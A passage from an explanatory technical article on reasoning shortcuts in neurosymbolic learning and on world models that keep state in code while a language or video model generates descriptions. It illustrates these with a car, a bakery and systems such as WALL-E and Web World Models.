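A shortcut is any α that satisfies this without reporting the true concepts. With the normal rule, the network must report neither a red light nor a pedestrian when the road is empty. In each of the other three situations, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both. That gives 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, ways to predict perfectly, and only one of them reports the true concepts. More images of the same situations would not rule out any of the other 26. A neural correction left the equation parameters undetermined in a similar way.

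Researchers noticed such failures from 2018 onwards, and Marconato and others analysed them formally in 2023. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues concludes that the risk depends on the rules, the situations in the training data, what the network can learn, and the training objective. Accuracy on the training task can't reveal a shortcut, and changing how the system combines its network with logic isn't enough to prevent one.

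A person inspecting the rules may not find the problem, either. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as "pedestrian or red light", which treats both concepts alike. It gives a counterexample in which concepts pass a test for telling them apart but can still trade meanings in a longer cycle. It also proves that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of either problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size.

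Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a network that always reports "not in the machine" will never break a rule that a jug can't be in the robot's hand and in the machine at once. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this problem from giving a concept the wrong meaning.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the car example, if the network treats all images of a situation alike, labelling one image of a pedestrian, one of a red light and one of both would reduce the 27 possibilities to one. Real images vary much more, so a practical system may need many labels for each concept.

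A less demanding version uses prototypes, labelled examples with which the network compares new images. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised the concepts' accuracy, measured by F1, from 4% to 96% on a task with handwritten digits and from 25% to 94% on a logic task about shapes. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that images of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. A concept such as "safe to pour" may look too different from one scene to the next to form such a cluster.

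Another option is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the car also learns the correct actions in emergencies, it has to recognise pedestrians, which reduces the 27 possibilities to four. In all four, the network recognises pedestrians correctly but may be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. This remedy needs data from a second task that separates the concepts the first one confuses. Adding a rule has a similar effect, but somebody has to know a rule that is true and informative.

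Some methods try to reveal shortcuts instead of preventing them. For example, researchers can train an ensemble of networks on the same task. If the networks agree on when to stop but disagree on whether there is a pedestrian, the data haven't determined what `pedestrian` means. This requires extra training, and someone still has to fix the concept. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without substantial labelling remains an open problem.

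### Pretrained models that answer questions in words

Most of this theory concerns networks that learn their concepts while trying to satisfy the rules. VisualPredicator and pix2pred don't train the vision-language model, so its answers can't change to fit the rules. The model learned what "pedestrian" and "red light" mean from other data, so it is unlikely to swap the two concepts entirely. The count of 27 possibilities therefore doesn't apply.

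A weaker form of the problem remains, because the software selects predicates by how well they predict outcomes or help the planner, regardless of what their names mean. Suppose a robot has tried a skill ten times, and an irrelevant predicate is true or false at random each time. The probability that it matches all ten outcomes is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one such predicate matches is about 4% with 46 candidates and 62% with 1,000.

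When demonstrations show only successes, any fact that happened to be true each time looks like a requirement. In pix2pred's Juice model, the robot can place a cup under the waste valve only if the cup is plastic, but the model has no such requirement for the juice valve. The planner would therefore never put a glass cup under the waste valve, even though the skill might work.

The published rules contain other examples. In a burger-making task, pix2pred selected a predicate called `clear5(robot)`. Picking up an object requires this predicate to be true and makes it false, and putting the object down makes it true again, so it means that the robot's hand is empty. In another version of the task, the predicate with this role is called `empty_hands0`. In the kitchen task, turning a knob raises a burner's recorded height above 1.59, and the rule for boiling the kettle requires this. The height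 apparently indicates that the burner is on. This predicate comes from the simulator's object features, not from the vision-language model.

The extra information in the prompts can also let a model answer without using the image. If the prompt says that the robot has just picked up a block successfully, the model can infer that the robot is holding it. This makes the training answers more accurate, but pix2pred has no previous action to mention when it reads the first image of a new task. A predicate that looked reliable in training may therefore be less reliable at the start of a test, when the planner depends on it most.

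The remedies take less work for a pretrained model, because a person can use labels to check its answers without retraining it. If a person checks 50 answers from typical scenes and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 6%. The most useful extra images are those where only one of two facts that usually occur together is true, such as images of a full jug outside the machine or an empty jug inside it. These checks would not reveal the plastic cup error, because the model may be right that the cup is plastic. To find that error, someone has to read the rule or try a glass cup.

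## Code that keeps the state while a generative model supplies text or images

VisualPredicator uses a vision-language model to turn images into facts that code can use. In other systems, code keeps the facts and a generative model turns them into images or text for a player or an agent. The generative model adds details that the code doesn't contain, and some of them can contradict the code.

Suppose a game includes a baker's shop with this rule:

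```python
def take_loaf(shop, player):
    if shop["loaves"] == 0:
        return "There is nothing to take."
    shop["loaves"] -= 1
    player["bag"].append("loaf")
    return "You take a loaf."
```

Suppose someone buys the last loaf in a shop, so `shop["loaves"]` is 0, but the generative model produces a picture or description with a loaf on the shelf, perhaps because bakeries in its training data usually have bread. The consequences depend on what the code and the model exchange, and on which of them the system follows when they disagree.

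### A video model that draws what the code computes

In *Code World Model*, Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026) had a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, build small game worlds and a video model draw them. An ordinary program handles frequent updates such as positions and collisions. The agent revises the program when an event needs new rules. In their main example, a player assassinates the ruler of a city. The agent might then add code for patrols and a succession, and this code would keep running while the player is elsewhere.

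An attack would pass through the system like this:

1. The player presses a button. The program checks the distance to the target and the weapon's range, and works out whether the blow lands.
2. The program updates the characters' positions and the target's health.
3. A simple renderer draws a rough version of each frame, called a proxy. Most objects are basic shapes, and a complicated object may be only a box.
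4. The coding agent writes a prompt that describes the characters, the setting and the action.
5. The video model turns the proxy video, the prompt and a reference picture of the first frame into a detailed video.

The proxy video has a sixteenth as many pixels as the finished video, and each pixel records the depth and category of what it shows. The video model supplies everything else, including materials, lighting and fine details of movement. The finished video could therefore appear to show a miss when the program has recorded a hit.

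In the paper's equations, generated images never change the program's state:

next program state = code(program state, action)

next visual state ~ video model(visual state, next program state)

Chen and colleagues also want the coding agent to store lasting visual details, such as a character's appearance, and supply them again when the character returns. In the prototype, the video model's memory is mostly pixels. It generates video in segments of about 5 seconds, each starting from the last 1.4 seconds of the previous segment and the original reference picture. If a guard's scar was last visible before those 1.4 seconds and is in neither the reference picture nor the prompt, the guard may return without it.

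The published pipeline never compares the finished video with the program's state, so a loaf that appears on the shelf in the video but isn't in the state would stay there. It would probably also appear in the next stretch of video, which starts from frames that contain it. If the player tried to take it, the program would return "There is nothing to take."

A proxy is also a poor way to show that something is absent. A bare shelf in a rough drawing could mean that the shelf is empty or that the video model is meant to fill in small objects. The paper's sample prompts avoid this ambiguity for characters by stating that no other people or creatures are present. A prompt for the shop would similarly have to state that the shelf is empty.

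Chen and colleagues trained the video model on 5.6 hours of play from Grand Theft Auto V, then used it for worlds in very different styles, including one with a wooden puppet that falls into a ravine. They report that the videos closely follow the proxy's positions, movements and camera angles, and that control is more precise than in three earlier video systems. Their evidence is example videos, with no scores for consistency or image quality, and the comparison does not cover speed. Consistency should be measurable, because the software that draws the proxy can record which object each pixel belongs to, and that record could be used to check how often the right object appears in the right place.

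The prototype also doesn't run live. A person plays the game in its rough form, and the video model renders the recording afterwards, so a false loaf could not have misled the player. The paper doesn't test whether an event like the assassination has consistent consequences over a long game.

### A language model that writes within fixed types

*Web World Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents seven demonstrations in which ordinary web code keeps the state and a language model writes the content. The code first computes the result of an action, such as whether a door opens or a player can afford an item. The language model then describes the new state. It must reply in JSON, a text format with named fields, and each field must have the type the programmer specified. If the call to the model fails, the software uses stored text or a template, so the world keeps working.

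A type check covers the form of a reply, not whether it is true. For the empty shop, the language model might return:

```json
{"title": "The Baker's Shop",
 "description": "One golden loaf sits on the shelf."}
```

The reply passes because both fields contain text, as required. A travel guide among the demonstrations has a similar problem. It gives a location near Nairobi the theme "desert-bloom". The theme is a permitted value, and Feng and colleagues call it correct, but it describes the location poorly because Nairobi is a green highland city.

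Their method for keeping places consistent could even cause the error in the shop. The software calculates a random seed from a place's coordinates, so the language model produces the same description on every visit without a database. One demonstration also stores the finished text under that seed. This suits a planet that never changes. In the shop, a description written when there was bread on the shelf would reappear after someone had bought the last loaf. Including the stock in the seed would prevent this, but the rest of the description might then change with every sale.

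In some of the demonstrations, generated content does change the state. In the card game AI Spire, the player can describe a new card in plain words. The language model returns a name, a description and a list of effect codes. In later fights, the game's code carries out only the effect codes. One sample card is described as dealing 7 damage and returning an attack card from the discard pile. If its codes covered only the damage, the card could still pass the type check.

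AI Spire also has a shop, where the language model generates the items on sale within limits on price and rarity. If the baker's shop worked this way, the language model could return a loaf as an item with a price, and the code would add it to the stock. The description and the state would agree, but only because the model had created a new loaf. That may be fine for a travelling merchant, but a game about a bread shortage would need a rule on where new loaves can come from, as well as a type for them.

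Another demonstration, AI Alchemy, lets the language model write new rules. Materials fall and mix on a grid, and when two of them meet for the first time, the language model proposes the result. The software stores this result as part of the transition function, so the same pair always produces the same result. In the paper's example, life and fire make ash, ash and water make nutrient mud, and mud helps life to spread. Because the world is invented, there is no recorded experience to test these rules against. The software can only limit quantities such as how fast a material decays, and an optional AI supervisor can add rain or fire if one material takes over.

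Feng and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear how often the generated text contradicts the state in any of these worlds.

### WALL-E: code that overrules a language model

WALL-E (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), one of the systems CASSANDRA was compared with, reverses the division of labour. A language model predicts whether an action will succeed and then describes the next state. Short Python rules check the prediction, and an applicable rule overrides it if the two disagree. The rule also returns an explanation and a suggestion, such as using a better tool to mine iron.

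A language model writes the rules after reading records of play. The software discards any rule that mispredicts a recorded outcome, then looks for a small set of rules that corrects as many of the language model's mistakes as possible. This method suits fixed rules better than random outcomes. If a stiff door opened only on some pushes, the software would discard the rule that a push always opens it after one failed push, and would use the language model's own guess instead.

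In the shop, the language model might predict that the player can take a loaf when there are none. A rule that requires at least one loaf would change that prediction to failure. But suppose the agent plans to look at the shelf first, and the language model adds a loaf to its description of the next state. Looking succeeds whether or not there is bread, so a rule about success would not correct the error. The planner starts the next step from the description with the added loaf, so the rule for taking a loaf allows the action. WALL-E's generated content can therefore change the state that its own rules check, at least until the agent makes a new observation.

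The 2025 version, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), adds a record of where the agent has seen objects, including those now out of view. This record could supply the correct stock, but the published update formula only adds new relations to old ones. Unless another step removes outdated entries, "loaf on shelf" would remain after the sale. The new version also predicts only success or failure. The researchers argue that the rest of the next state follows from this, and that predicting it directly would add noise from random events such as weather and passing creatures.

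The original paper tested the parts separately on tasks in the game Minecraft.

| Rules given to the acting model | World model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 37% |
| No | Language model alone | 38% |
| Yes | None | 61% |
| No | Language model with rules | 69% |
| Yes | Language model with rules | 67% |

Looking ahead with an uncorrected language model barely helped. Most of the improvement came from the rules, even without a world model to apply them. Putting the rules in the world model instead raised success from 61% to 69%, and three quarters of that gain came from the tasks involving gold.

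### How accurately language models simulate by themselves

WALL-E needs few rules only if the language model is usually right. Wang, Todd and colleagues concluded in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) that GPT-4 was still unreliable. Training on the environment helps a lot. Li and colleagues report in their survey that fine-tuned language models have since predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text environments such as a simulated household. Even at that rate, errors add up over a long run.

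Real software is harder to simulate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict how software responds, using more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. They then compared 2,170 predictions with the real responses, using another language model to score each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

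Their larger model had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 58.3. These scores are not the percentage of correct predictions. The scoring allows for details that a simulator could not know, such as exact timestamps, so those don't explain the low averages. The best score for predicting search results was 37.8, compared with 70.1 for calls to software tools.

A second test used small programs to check specific requirements. The table shows how often the models passed when they had to reproduce an error or remember changes made earlier in a long session.

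| Model | Terminal, errors | Terminal, long sessions | Tool calls, errors | Tool calls, long sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 53.7% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0% | 56.1% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger model | 77.7% | 51.2% | 75.7% | 78.0% |

In the terminal, the models were much better at reproducing an error than at tracking files and settings. An ordinary program tracks these exactly, which is a good reason to keep the state in code. The gap didn't appear for tool calls, so the difficulty depends on the environment. The tests date from June 2026, and newer models may do better.

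Zuo and colleagues call state the bottleneck, because the simulator becomes less faithful without a detailed description of the starting conditions. An agent that scored 32.4 on a tool-use benchmark before training in simulation scored 31.5 after training in an uncontrolled simulation, and 36.1 after training with detailed instructions for the simulator. Those instructions also added deliberate errors and withheld some results, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of describing the state.

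A simulator can be useful for training without matching the real world. In another experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained an agent to search for information in fictional worlds. It scored 50.3 on a test of real web searches, compared with 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine. The researchers based each fictional world on a database of 300 to 500 rows. As in *Web World Models*, structured records fixed important facts and a language model generated text around them.

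### Reading what the generator added

The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes code-based world models, including Web World Models, as interpretable and verifiable. That is true of the part written in code. In Chen and colleagues' system, a person can trace a successful attack to a distance and a weapon's range, but can't trace the colour of a coat that the video model made up. Changing the range would change which attacks land, though the video might not show the difference clearly.

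Generated content is readable as part of the state only if the software writes it back as typed data. A new card in AI Spire has effect codes that a person can read, and changing one changes what the card does. A reaction in AI Alchemy is a stored rule that a person can inspect or delete. The loaf in the shop's description appears only in the text, so a person can read about it, but searching the stock won't find it and no rule can use it.

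A typed field doesn't have to affect anything. If the language model sets a planet's `hazard` field to "acid rain", the rain has no effect unless some code reads the field. A reader has to find that code to learn what `hazard` means in practice.

Each of WALL-E's rules is easy to read, but together they are a misleading description of the world, because the software removes rules that cover only cases the language model already predicts correctly. The remaining rules mostly cover the model's mistakes. If no rule states that bread costs money, bread may be free, or the language model may already predict the payment correctly. WALL-E's readable rules correct a neural predictor, the reverse of HDTwinGen, in which a neural component corrects a readable equation. Deleting a WALL-E rule restores the language model's own prediction, which can be found only by running the model. A different language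 model might make different mistakes and need different rules.

Writing more of the generated content back into the state would make that content easier to read, but somebody has to decide which details to store as fields. The system also needs another model to recognise those details in a finished picture. If that model mistakes a shadow on the shelf for a loaf, the code will wrongly add bread to the stock.
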